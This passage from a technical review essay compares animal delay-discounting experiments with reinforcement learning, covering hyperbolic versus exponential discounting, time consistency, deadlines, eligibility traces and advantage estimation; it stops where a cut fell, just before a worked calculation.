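In practice, designers often deal with this by setting γ close to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores agents by their average reward but trains them with well-known discounted algorithms, citing a proof that every optimal policy for a γ sufficiently close to 1 also maximises the average. How close γ must be depends on the task. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) observes that the approach works particularly well when the best action is much better than the alternatives, and argues for optimising the average directly.

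### The wait after the reward

Plain rate maximisation does not explain the pigeons' choices. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so the large reward gave them twice as much food per second at every D, yet they still took the small one when D was near zero. Namboodiri and colleagues list more than a dozen studies in which animals did not always choose the larger reward even though both options took the same total time.

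Ecologists responded by suggesting that animals maximise the rate within a single trial, r/t, and ignore the time after the food. In the wild this could be a sensible shortcut, because animals rarely choose between options that differ in how long they must wait after eating. But r/t is the hyperbola with c = 0, which would make k infinite, so that an immediate reward of any size would beat any delayed one. Measured values of k are finite. A model in which the bird ignores the post-reward delay but counts D plus some constant c fits better. This bird switches from the small reward to the large one when D + c = 4, or at D = 3 if c = 1, even though the large one always yields more.

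In *Computerized intertemporal choice task in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with/without postreward delay*, Sato, Sakai and Hirata (2021) count a 1985 study of four pigeons by Logue, Smith and Rachlin among those in which animals responded to the post-reward delay, but much less than to the amount of food or the delay before it. A constant c only approximates this partial neglect.

In 1996, the biologists Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson suggested why animals may fail to account for the delay after a reward. An animal learns the value of a cue when the reward arrives, by connecting the reward with what came before it. Nothing worth learning about marks the end of the post-reward delay, so the animal never connects that delay with the cue it chose. Equal-length trials make this worse, because the animal can only recognise the small reward as the worse choice by learning that a short wait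 before the food goes with a long wait after it.

If that is right, making the second wait visible should make animals look more patient. Pearson and colleagues tested this with two rhesus monkeys in *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (2010). Each option was a grey vertical bar on a screen with a coloured stripe across it. The stripe's colour showed the amount of juice, the length of the bar above the stripe showed the delay before the juice, and the length below showed the delay afterwards. The monkey chose a bar by looking at it. The bar then shrank from the top, and the monkey got the juice when the top reached the stripe. In the standard version the screen then went blank, while in the cued version the rest of the bar kept shrinking until the trial ended.

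In the standard version, the monkeys' fitted k values were 0.48 and 0.22 per second, so juice lost half its value in about 2 to 5 seconds. In two cued versions, one of which also required the monkeys to keep looking at the bar, the estimates fell to 0.11 and 0.04, and juice took around 10 to 20 seconds to lose half its value. Practice alone doesn't explain the drop, because the monkeys had trained on the standard version until their choices were stable, and their discounting rose again when the experimenters went back to it.

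Cueing greatly reduced the monkeys' apparent discounting but did not make them perfect rate maximisers. Hyperbolic models still fitted their choices best in every condition, mostly in versions that included the post-reward delay but gave it too little weight. When cued and uncued blocks alternated within a session, the monkeys discounted about equally in both, and the difference appeared only once they had cued sessions exclusively. They apparently had to learn from the bars over several days rather than simply read off the total wait. They also had little to gain from choosing better, since even in the uncued task they earned 89 and 92 per cent of the juice available.

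Tommy Blanchard and colleagues followed this up in 2013 with three experiments, which Namboodiri and colleagues describe. Monkeys chose between options, and no cue marked the delay after each reward. In the first experiment, randomly shuffling these delays between the options did not change the monkeys' choices, so they had evidently not learned which delay followed which reward. In the second, a small squirt of juice, the same for both options, marked the end of the delay, and the monkeys chose the larger reward more often. Kacelnik and Bateson's explanation predicts this, since a reward at the end of the delay gives the animal something to learn from.

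The third experiment gave both options the same post-reward delay and varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. Taking the earlier reward now made the trial shorter, as in the table's 1-second-gap column, and rate maximisation predicts that k will fall as the delay grows. While k did fall, the monkeys behaved as if the delay were shorter than it was, at every length tested. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that this happens because an animal keeps time more precisely when it has more control over the outcome. On this account, the animal can't do anything useful during the post-reward delay, so it tracks that period poorly and underestimates it.

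Sato and colleagues studied what happens without a post-reward delay, when choosing the smaller reward could increase the reward rate. Four chimpanzees chose between arrays of red squares on a touchscreen, where each square stood for a banana-flavoured pellet. When trials were equal in length, they preferred the larger reward. Without the post-reward delay, two of the four switched to the smaller reward and earned more pellets per minute. An experimenter who ignored trial length would have called those two impulsive. People responded similarly in a 2012 study by Genty and colleagues, choosing the larger reward more often when the experimenters equalised the length of the trials.

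The review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* suggests that animals may try to maximise their long-term reward rate, but without fully accounting for the time involved.

### Monkeys that wait better when they forage

If the delay task gives a false impression of impatience, animals should look more patient in a task they understand better. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, had four rhesus monkeys do both tasks on the same days. In the foraging task, a monkey could stay in a "patch" and get juice after 0.6 seconds, or leave. The first helping was 333 microlitres, and each further one was about 22 microlitres smaller. Leaving brought no juice and a wait of 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, but it reset the patch to its full amount. To maximise its reward rate, a monkey should leave when the next helping would bring less juice per second than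 it can average over the whole task. A monkey that discounts delay steeply should stay much longer, because the reward for leaving comes several seconds later.

In the delay task, the monkeys had k values between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, which is typical for the species. Blanchard and Hayden used each monkey's k to predict when it would leave a patch, including the discounted value of later trials. All four monkeys left much earlier than predicted. The rate-maximising formula, which has no parameters to fit, predicted leaving times more accurately for every monkey, although three of the four stayed slightly longer than it predicted after Blanchard and Hayden removed outlying blocks. A monkey's k on a given day also didn't predict how long it overstayed that day, but with 12 to 30 sessions per monkey, Blanchard and Hayden could easily have missed a weak relation.

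In the foraging task, the delay the monkeys have to weigh comes before the next reward, and a bar on the screen shows how long it is. There is no long unmarked wait after the juice. So the result fits the idea that the monkeys' steep discounting in the delay task came from that task's structure. A stranger result points the same way. Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, gave three monkeys a sequence of five squirts of juice, half a second apart, and then let them choose whether to have it again. The monkeys preferred sequences with the largest squirt at the end, and a hyperbola could fit that preference only with a negative k. But they were judging a sequence they had just experienced, so their preference may reflect what they remembered best.

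### Rats that don't

Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*. Their rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a patch that gave less with each press. They could leave by poking their nose into a hole, and reached a fresh patch after a travel delay. As foraging theory predicts, the rats stayed longer in richer patches and when travel took longer, but they consistently stayed longer than was best.

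Two of the manipulations changed the rats' behaviour in ways that are hard to explain if the rats were maximising reward rate. In one, each harvest took 15 seconds in total, and the experimenters gave the sugar water either at once or after 3 seconds. The reward rate was the same, but the eight rats left their patches about 2.3 harvests earlier when the sugar water was delayed. In the other, the experimenters doubled every reward and every delay. This also should not change when a rate maximiser leaves, but the rats stayed about 1.9 harvests longer.

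If rats ignore the delay after each reward, that could explain the 15-second result, so Kane and colleagues tested this with eight other rats. They lengthened the delay from 3 to 12 seconds, which makes staying less worthwhile. The rats left about 1.4 harvests earlier and overstayed by no more than before, so they had noticed the longer delay.

The same eight rats then did a standard delay task in two versions, one with a fixed post-reward delay and one with trials of fixed length. In the fixed-length version, waiting for the larger reward doesn't lower the reward rate, so a rate maximiser should ignore the delay before it. The rats' choices still depended on that delay, but only about two-thirds as strongly as in the other version. The rats seem to have been sensitive to the effect of waiting on reward rate, but also to have disliked waiting more than that effect explains.

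Kane and colleagues fitted a range of models to both tasks. The best model discounted reward by a weighted sum of a fast and a slow exponential. They call this quasi-hyperbolic, though economists use that term for the beta-delta form. It fit better than models in which the rats underestimated the delay after the reward or overestimated the delay before it. For three of the eight rats, a curve fitted to the foraging task predicted the delay task better than one fitted to the delay task itself.

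They suggest that earlier studies failed to connect the two tasks because they used simpler curves and often counted only the next reward. The second reason explains little of the failure. Counting all future rewards gave a better fit within the delay task, but the model that counted only the next reward predicted foraging better for six of the eight rats. The more flexible curve may matter more, but nobody has shown that it would make the prediction succeed for Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys. The studies also differed in species, training and how visible the delays were. The rat results rule out the simple version of the rate account, in which animals would maximise reward rate if they noticed the wait after the food.

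### A limited look at the past

Namboodiri and colleagues keep rate maximisation but change the period over which the animal calculates it. An animal can't know what rewards the future holds, so it uses its recent past as a guide. In their theory, it looks back over a window of T seconds in which it earned R units of reward, and picks the option that gives the highest rate over the window and the coming wait together:

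(R + r)/(T + t).

The equivalent value at the moment of choice is (r − at)/(1 + t/T), where a = R/T is the recent reward rate. This has the same form as Sutlief and colleagues' expression, but here discounting is steeper when the animal looks back over a shorter window.

The theory explains why animals could prefer the small reward in equal-length trials, since the period that the animal counts ends before the post-reward delay. For the pigeons' pair, the two options are equal when D = 4 + 2R − T. Suppose a bird had recently been eating at the highest rate the 60-second trials allowed, 4 seconds of food a minute. It would prefer an immediate small reward only if its window were shorter than about 4.6 seconds, under a tenth of a trial. It is not obvious why an animal trying to estimate its long-run reward rate would look back over so short a time. Namboodiri and colleagues point to changing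 environments, the difficulty of keeping track over long periods and the danger of going too long without food, but these reasons don't determine the window's length in advance.

They also object to explaining Blanchard and colleagues' 2013 results by biased timing alone. They argue that humans and other animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately, far better than the monkeys' choices would imply if poor timing were the only cause. Their own explanation is that a longer post-reward delay lowers the recent reward rate, so the animal gives up less reward by waiting. They have a competing theory, but Kane and colleagues' comparison of models gives their objection some independent support.

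An animal could time intervals well and still give some of them too little weight. Sutlief and colleagues, who include Shuler from the earlier paper, now think animals err by underweighting the time spent outside an option compared with the time spent on it. In their formula, if an animal shrinks the outside time and the rewards earned in it by the same proportion, the outside rate stays correct, so the animal still accepts or rejects a single offer correctly. But the smaller t_out makes value fall faster with delay. Such an animal would seem rational when it decides whether to take one prey item and impatient when it chooses between two rewards, which is roughly the pattern that field and laboratory studies report.

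### Matching the trials before comparing an animal with a program

The argument about pigeons and monkeys also applies to tests for "animal-like" discounting in trained agents. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly lets an agent choose between two rewards, with a short fixed gap c after each, and finds that a hyperbola fits its choices well. If the agent was trained to maximise its average reward, choosing this way may be the best policy available. The fitted k should then be close to 1/c, and doubling the gap should halve it, whereas a bias would not have to change with the gap.

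Trials of fixed length are a better starting point, because a program that maximises its average reward should then take the larger reward at every D. If it takes the smaller one when D is short, either it discounts or it hasn't learned what follows the reward. To tell which, one could add the remaining post-reward delay to the program's input, as the monkey experiments suggest, and check whether it still prefers the smaller reward. Offering the choice again after most of D has passed would then show whether the program abandons its earlier plan.

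Unlike all the animal experiments, many simulated tasks end the episode when the reward arrives and then reset the environment. An agent trained to maximise the return of each episode separately gains nothing by starting the next one sooner. A pigeon in a session with short gaps between trials does gain by finishing early, because it reaches the next trial sooner. If the pigeon takes the small reward and the agent waits, they may be equally good at the different problems they have been set.

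## Why a single exponential discount factor gives consistent preferences

If an experimenter has matched the trials and found that an agent discounts delay, whether its preferences can reverse depends on one ratio, d(t + s)/d(t). This is the fraction of a reward's discounted value that remains when its delay increases from t to t + s steps.

Let the agent choose between a reward A after t steps and a larger reward B after t + s steps. It waits for B when B × d(t + s) is greater than A × d(t), which is the same as

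d(t + s)/d(t) > A/B.

The right-hand side doesn't contain t. If the left-hand side doesn't depend on t either, the inequality holds at every t or at none, so adding the same delay to both rewards never changes the choice. If the left-hand side does depend on t, an experimenter can produce a reversal by choosing amounts for which A/B lies between two of its values. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives figures for a hyperbolic agent with k = 1. At t = 0, one more step of delay leaves half of a reward's value, but at t = 9 it leaves 10/11. So if two rewards are one step apart and the later one is between 1.1 and 2 times as large as the earlier one, this agent's preference reverses between t = 0 and t = 9.

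Only exponential discounting keeps the ratio constant. If γ is the ratio for s = 1, then setting t = 0 gives d(1)/d(0) = γ, and since d(0) = 1, d(1) = γ. Each further step multiplies the weight by γ, so d(2) = γ², d(3) = γ³ and in general d(t) = γ^t. Preferences between whole streams of reward are also consistent, because delaying both streams by s steps multiplies every term in their sums by γ^s, which can't change which stream is worth more.

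In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) proved a version of this for a person who is using up a fixed stock of goods and can revise their plan at any moment. The person always keeps to the original plan only if the weight they put on future enjoyment falls by a constant proportion per unit of time, which Strotz called the "harmony case". In that case, someone dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958 chooses the same division whether they decide in 1956 or in 1957.

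A preference for particular dates, as in Schwarz's wine example, doesn't break this rule. Strotz counted such a preference as part of the enjoyment itself, and a designer can likewise include it in an agent's reward.

### Why the Bellman equation needs the constant ratio

Most reinforcement learning methods depend on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by the value of the next one. If chance plays no part, it is

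V(s_t) = max [r_t + γ V(s_(t+1))],

where the maximum is over the available actions. TD learning uses the same relation to correct its estimates. The equation reduces everything after the next step to a single number, V(s_(t+1)), which is possible only if the agent will rank its later options tomorrow as it ranks them today.

A hyperbolic agent's preferences can reverse as rewards get closer. Suppose an agent with k = 1 is one step from a fork where it can collect 1 unit immediately or 1.6 units a step later. At the fork, these options are worth 1 and 0.8, so the value function keeps only the value of the first. One step earlier, they are worth 0.5 and 0.533, so the agent prefers the second option, which the value function leaves out.

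*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) separates two properties that exponential discounting combines. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. The first property is that weights multiply, so that D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for any time u between s and t. The second is that the weight depends only on the delay t − s. The Bellman equation still holds with only the first property, but the discount factor γ then changes with the date. The equation fails when only the second property holds, as in ordinary hyperbolic discounting.

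Exponential discounting also makes repeated value updates lead to one answer, because each full round of updates shrinks the differences between two candidate sets of values (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). With γ = 0.9, the largest difference shrinks by at least a tenth each time. A hyperbolic agent has no such guarantee over an unlimited future, because the ratio between its successive discount weights approaches 1. Its total value may not be finite either. One unit of reward per step forever is worth 10 units at γ = 0.9, but infinitely many under 1/(1 + kt). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that raising the hyperbola to a power greater than 1 keeps the total finite when rewards are bounded.

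### Discounting that changes with age

The proof assumed that the agent measures every delay from the present. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop this assumption and let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each age, its weights on future rewards are proportional to the weights it started with for those same rewards. The constant of proportion can differ from age to age, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. If the weights must also depend only on delay, they must take the form γ^t.

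An agent can therefore discount hyperbolically and still be consistent if it measures time from its own start. The table shows an example with k = 1, in which the agent chooses between 1 unit at step 5 and 2 units at step 8. It gives the values when the agent first makes its plan and when the smaller reward becomes available. In the second column of values, both rows are scaled so that an immediate unit is worth 1.

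| Where the hyperbola starts | Values at step 0 (1 unit, 2 units) | Values at step 5 (1 unit, 2 units) |
|---|---|---|
| At the present moment | 0.167 and 0.222 | 1 and 0.5 |
| At the agent's first step | 0.167 and 0.222 | 1 and 1.333 |

Both agents plan to wait, but only the second does so. It grows more patient as it ages, which Lattimore and Hutter compare to people becoming less short-sighted as they get older. It never abandons a plan, even though it would choose 1 unit immediately over 2 units three steps later if offered the choice at step 0, and would wait for the 2 units if offered the same choice at step 5.

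Schultheis and colleagues arrive at the same rule by treating the discount function S as the probability that the agent survives to collect a reward. S is hyperbolic for certain kinds of uncertainty about a constant hazard rate. At time t, the agent weights a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the chance of surviving to τ given that it has survived to t. Dividing by S(t) rescales every future weight equally, so the original plan remains the best.

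Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up with nothing. Their agent values rewards on the current step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. It can collect only one reward, at any step it chooses, worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. On the first step it prefers to wait for the 2/3. On the second it prefers to wait for the 3/4, and because the next reward is always slightly larger, it waits forever. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third step.

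Programs for chess-like games often look ahead a fixed number of moves, which is this kind of discounting with a longer horizon. According to Lattimore and Hutter, serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer such a series of rewards. They also prove that if an agent's weights change only slightly from one step to the next, apart from rescaling, it loses little value by changing its plans. Rounding errors in γ^t therefore can't cause the endless waiting.

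### Agents that know they will change their minds

Strotz described two strategies for an agent that foresees its own inconsistency. The first is precommitment, in which the agent restricts its future choices, as Laibson's savers do. Strotz's example was taking a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, at the cost of some interest. The second is consistent planning, in which the agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

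Lattimore and Hutter model consistent planning as a game with one player for each time step. Each player picks the action for its step and values the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights. In their example, the first player can end the game for a reward it values at 8. If it continues, the second player chooses between two sequences, which the first player values at 5 and 9. The second player has different weights and prefers the one the first player values at 5. So the first player should end the game and take the 8, even though a sequence it values at 9 was possible.

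Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone, under conditions that stop the distant future from mattering too much. But there may be more than one equilibrium. The agent that waited forever has two: it is willing to collect on odd-numbered steps in one and on even-numbered steps in the other. The first yields 1/2 and the second 2/3, but both satisfy the definition of equilibrium, so the definition can't be used to choose between them. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as a further reason to give agents consistent discount functions.

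Learning such an equilibrium is harder than learning an ordinary optimal policy, and the methods are recent. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited, because almost all existing methods assume consistent preferences. Ko and Huh avoid the Bellman equation by simulating many futures from a given moment, discounting each from that moment, and using the results to choose the action.

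### Three agents at the gym

Agents that discount hyperbolically can therefore behave differently in the same situation. Skalse and Abate (2025) show this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* with an agent that can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying gives a reward of −1. On the next step, the agent can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 one step later.

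With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Skalse and Abate define three policies that deal with this conflict differently:

| Policy | Rule | Behaviour | Total reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keep to the plan that was best at the start | Buys and exercises | 13 |
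| Naive | Follow whatever plan looks best now | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Choose the best action given what it will do later | Goes home at once | 0 |

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting all three rules give the same policies. With any other function of delay, a designer must specify which rule the agent follows, and only the naive agent abandons a plan it expected to carry out.

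A training method can settle this without the designer intending it. Suppose a program scores whole episodes by their hyperbolically discounted reward from the first step and adjusts the policy to raise the score. The highest-scoring policy is the resolute one, which buys the membership and uses it. If the program instead learns the value of each action from what the agent does afterwards, discounting hyperbolically from the moment of that action, it learns that the agent goes home after buying. The agent then stops buying, as a sophisticated agent would, but without explicit reasoning about its future self. A planner that recomputes the best plan at every step behaves naively. So a hyperbolic objective alone doesn't determine whether training will produce an agent that breaks its plans.

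The sophisticated agent will use a commitment key like Rachlin and Green's, but the naive agent sees no advantage in it because it already expects to wait for the larger reward.

### Policies that cannot see the time

The resolute agent often has to know how much time has passed, because it may reach the same situation at step 2 in one episode and step 20 in another, and its original discount weights can favour different actions at those times. Skalse and Abate prove that in some tasks no policy that depends only on the current situation is resolute. In tasks that are sure to end, naive and sophisticated policies never need to track elapsed time, because both discount afresh from the present.

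Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic agent whose policy takes no account of elapsed time. Schultheis and colleagues object that such a policy cannot model preference reversals, and Moghimi and colleagues agree. The objection holds when the reversal consists of refusing to wait an extra day for a larger reward on the first day but accepting the identical offer a year later. If the agent sees the same input both times, its policy gives the same answer. But in a front-end delay test, the input can show how far away the rewards are, as a signal did for some of the pigeons. The agent can then plan to wait for the larger reward while both are distant, and take the smaller one when it is close. This reproduces the animals' inconsistency, although the agent still can't always follow a fixed hyperbolic plan.

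Moghimi and colleagues make the plan possible by giving the agent the time step as an input and replacing γ with the one-step ratio for that time:

Q_t(s_t, a) = r_t + [d(t + 1)/d(t)] × max Q_(t+1)(s_(t+1), a′).

Q_t is the value of taking action a at time t, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Because this ratio depends on the agent's age, all the weights stay proportional to the original ones, so the agent is consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. In practice, Moghimi and colleagues approximate the hyperbola by a mixture of exponential value functions and update the mixture's weights over time so that the agent keeps pursuing its original objective.

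They tested this on 50 Atari video games with k = 0.05, training each agent three times per game. The consistent agent scored higher than a version with fixed mixture weights in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. Some of that advantage came from the consistent agent's access to the time. When the fixed-weight version also had access to it, the consistent agent scored higher in 33 games, with a median improvement of 8 per cent.

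The rest of the gain may not come from consistency itself. As time passes, the mixture gives more weight to the value functions with the largest γ, so the agent also becomes more patient, which could raise its score by itself. In 36 games, the consistent agent beat an agent that always used the largest γ, which suggests that more patience isn't the whole explanation. But that other agent wasn't given the time step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting.

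Their other experiment does not show a preference reversal, although they interpret it as one. A simulated investor could spend its wealth on a goal worth 1,000 at period 15 or save for one worth 2,000 at period 30, the last period. With k = 0.05, the trained agent took the early goal in 44 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for an agent with γ = 0.99. But reward was available only at those two periods. Under the hyperbola, a unit of reward at period 30 is worth 0.7 of a unit at period 15. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.977 has the same relative weights, and so would make the same plans. The result shows that the hyperbolic agent was more impatient in this task than the agent with γ = 0.99.

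### Reading goals and discounting from behaviour

Different combinations of reward and discounting can produce the same behaviour, which makes it harder to infer either from an agent's actions alone. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's reward function from its actions, usually by assuming that the agent discounts exponentially. Suppose an agent buys a gym membership but goes home instead of exercising. It might be a naive hyperbolic discounter that values the benefits of exercise, or an exponential discounter that enjoys owning a membership and has no interest in exercise. More observations of the same choice would not show which explanation is correct.

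Skalse and Abate show that this problem remains even with unlimited data. They consider agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, because this behaviour reveals more about an agent's rewards than always taking the best action would. Suppose an observer knows the agent's discount function and sees its complete policy in one environment. In almost any environment that is sure to end, the observer could find two reward functions that explain the policy equally well but predict different behaviour under another discount function. This holds whenever the two discount functions differ in how much value the first step of delay removes. The observer therefore can't reliably learn a person's goals from their hyperbolic behaviour and then compute what they would do if they discounted exponentially.

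Schultheis and colleagues estimate the parameters of the discount function from an agent's decisions, and test the method on two simulated problems. A trained program is easier to study than a person in one respect, because its designer has written down the reward. But the program may have learned to value something that merely accompanied the reward in training, so an apparent preference for early reward could be a preference for some other feature of the early option. To check this, an experimenter can swap such features between the early and late options while keeping each option's amount and delay the same.

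A model of an agent can also be useful in practice even if the agent discounts differently. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who discounted hyperbolically and a program that decided when to encourage them towards a distant goal, such as regular physiotherapy. When the program also had to learn how its environment worked, it made better decisions by modelling the people with a well-chosen exponential discount factor, even though the hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately.

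### Deadlines, hidden clocks and wrong estimates

The consistency theorem allows an exponential agent to make different choices in different situations. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, an agent with γ = 0.55 wouldn't buy the membership, because the full plan is worth about −0.7 to it. If it were given a free membership, it would exercise, because the remaining costs and benefits are worth 0.5. This isn't a preference reversal, because only the first decision includes the cost of the membership.

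Deadlines cause larger changes. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump, it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent that can see the time remaining learns this policy, so it declines the jump on every step but the last. This switch is part of its policy from the start and is a sound response to the deadline.

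The same explanation covers some stranger behaviour. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. They also simulated a driver in a queue of cars who could overtake with a 10 per cent risk of crashing. Overtaking is worth the risk when little time is left to reach the exit, but a driver with plenty of time can get there safely by staying in the queue.

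Setting γ to 1 doesn't make an agent inconsistent either. The ratio d(t + s)/d(t) is then always 1, so the agent prefers the larger of two rewards whenever both arrive before the episode ends. But in a careless experiment, a deadline can make the agent's choices look like a preference reversal. Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps and, at step 8, an agent with γ = 1 can choose between 1 unit immediately and 2 units three steps later. It takes the 1 unit, because the 2 units would arrive after the episode ends. If the experimenter instead asks at step 0 and adds a delay of 5 steps to both rewards, both arrive in time and the agent waits for the 2 units. This looks like the pigeons' switch, though the agent doesn't discount. The experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the steps on which the two rewards arrive, both before the deadline, and varying when the agent chooses.

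A horizon that moves with the agent, by contrast, can make its preferences inconsistent. Consider an agent that counts rewards equally over five steps, starting with the current one, and ignores any later rewards. Given a choice between 1 unit in two steps and 2 units in five, it plans to take the smaller reward because the larger one is beyond its horizon. Two steps later, the larger reward is within the horizon, so the agent waits for it. This reversal is in the opposite direction to the pigeons'.

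A deadline leads to errors if the agent can't observe the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues put an agent on a small grid with a reward of 50 at a goal in one corner and a reward of 20 at a goal in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put. An agent that didn't observe it always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time, because it had learned one average value for situations that looked identical but had different amounts of time left. Its preferences were consistent, but its value estimates were wrong, and adding the remaining time to its input corrected them.

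Some deadlines are artificial. Designers often reset a simulation every few hundred steps to give the agent varied experience, although the real task has no end. If the agent treats the reset as the end of the task, it learns to assign no value to anything after the reset. Pardo and colleagues instead had the agent count the estimated value of the last situation before the reset. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

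Errors in learned values can produce a reversal even when the agent sees everything it needs. An agent with γ = 0.9 should prefer a reward of 2 units to a reward of 1 unit three steps earlier, however far away they are. Suppose it has learned the correct values for when the smaller reward is five steps away, but estimates the larger reward at 0.95 instead of 1.458 once the smaller one is immediate. It will plan to wait for the larger reward and then take the smaller one, though it has learned nothing new and nothing unexpected has happened. Its behaviour is inconsistent even though its objective is consistent. Lattimore and Hutter's limit on the damage doesn't apply, because it concerns small errors in the discount weights, not errors in the learned values. Whether incomplete training tends to produce errors of this kind depends on how the agent passes credit back over a delay.

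## How eligibility traces and incomplete learning penalise delayed rewards

One-step TD learning carries a delayed reward back by only one situation per run. Eligibility traces speed this up by letting one reward update many earlier estimates at once.

The standard method, TD(λ), gives every situation s a trace e(s), which starts at zero. Cichosz, in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, sets out the rules for updating the traces and the estimates. At each step, the agent does four things:

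1. It multiplies every trace by γλ.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the current situation.
3. It calculates the TD error, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).
4. It updates every estimate in proportion to its trace: V(s) ← V(s) + η δ_t e(s).

If the agent visited a situation once, k steps ago, that situation's trace is now (γλ)^k. With λ = 0, only the current situation has a trace, and the method is one-step TD. With λ = 1, traces shrink only by a factor of γ per step.

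In the earlier example with four situations and 2 units of reward in the last (γ = 0.9, η = 0.5), the first three steps of the first run change nothing, because every estimate is zero and no reward has arrived. In the last situation the TD error is 2, and each estimate increases by half the error times its trace. The table gives the estimates after this run.

| Steps before the reward | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | Final value |
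|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

With λ = 1, every estimate is already half its final value. With λ = 0.8, the estimates fall by 28 per cent per step of delay instead of 10 per cent. An agent that used these estimates to choose would be too impatient, but its preferences would be consistent over time because the curve is still exponential.

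The extra impatience wears off in the tabular case, where each situation has its own separate estimate. Once the estimates equal the true values for the agent's policy, the TD errors average zero. Multiplying them by a trace leaves the average at zero, so λ changes how fast the agent learns the values but not the values it finally reaches. Sutton proved in 1988 that the estimates converge for λ = 0, and Dayan extended the proof to other values of λ in 1992. (When a neural network produces the estimates, different situations share parameters, and the final values can depend on λ.)

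Long traces can make learning much faster. George (2023), in *Theta Sequences as Eligibility Traces*, simulated an agent moving round a 2-metre circular track with a small reward at one point. With short traces, the learned value spread back from the reward over many laps, while long traces gave credit to the whole track at once. But long traces also make the estimates noisier, because they connect each situation with everything that happens afterwards, including unrelated chance events. Designers therefore often choose a λ between 0 and 1.

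### A steeper discount in policy training

Methods that train a policy directly make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The size of this difference is the action's advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it by adding up the TD errors that follow the action:

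A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

The weights are those of an eligibility trace, counted forwards from the action instead of backwards from the reward.

Suppose the value function predicts zero everywhere, as it might early in training. Each TD error is then the reward at that step, so a reward t steps after the action is weighted by (γλ)^t. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this weight halves in about 11 steps, compared with 69 for γ alone. If the agent can have 1 unit now or 2 units in 20 steps, the later reward is worth 1.64 when discounted by γ alone but 0.59 when discounted by γλ, so training pushes the policy towards taking the 1 unit now.

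This steeper discount is still exponential, so it produces impatience without preference reversals.

An accurate value function removes the penalty that λ adds. If an action leads to a reward in 20 steps, the estimate for the next situation already includes that reward. The whole benefit then appears in the first TD error, which λ doesn't shrink, and the later errors average zero. Schulman and colleagues analyse training that aims to maximise total undiscounted reward. They conclude that a γ below 1 always biases training away from that aim, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the value function is inaccurate. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

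Language models can generate thousands of words before a single final reward. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out that with λ = 0.95, almost no signal from that reward reaches the early words. According to *TPPO* (2026), better value estimates can reduce this problem.

### Half-learned values reverse preferences the wrong way

The impatience caused by a poor value function is exponential before the value function has learned anything, but follows a different curve once it has partly learned. The following calculation does not come from a published source, but it uses only the one-step TD rule.

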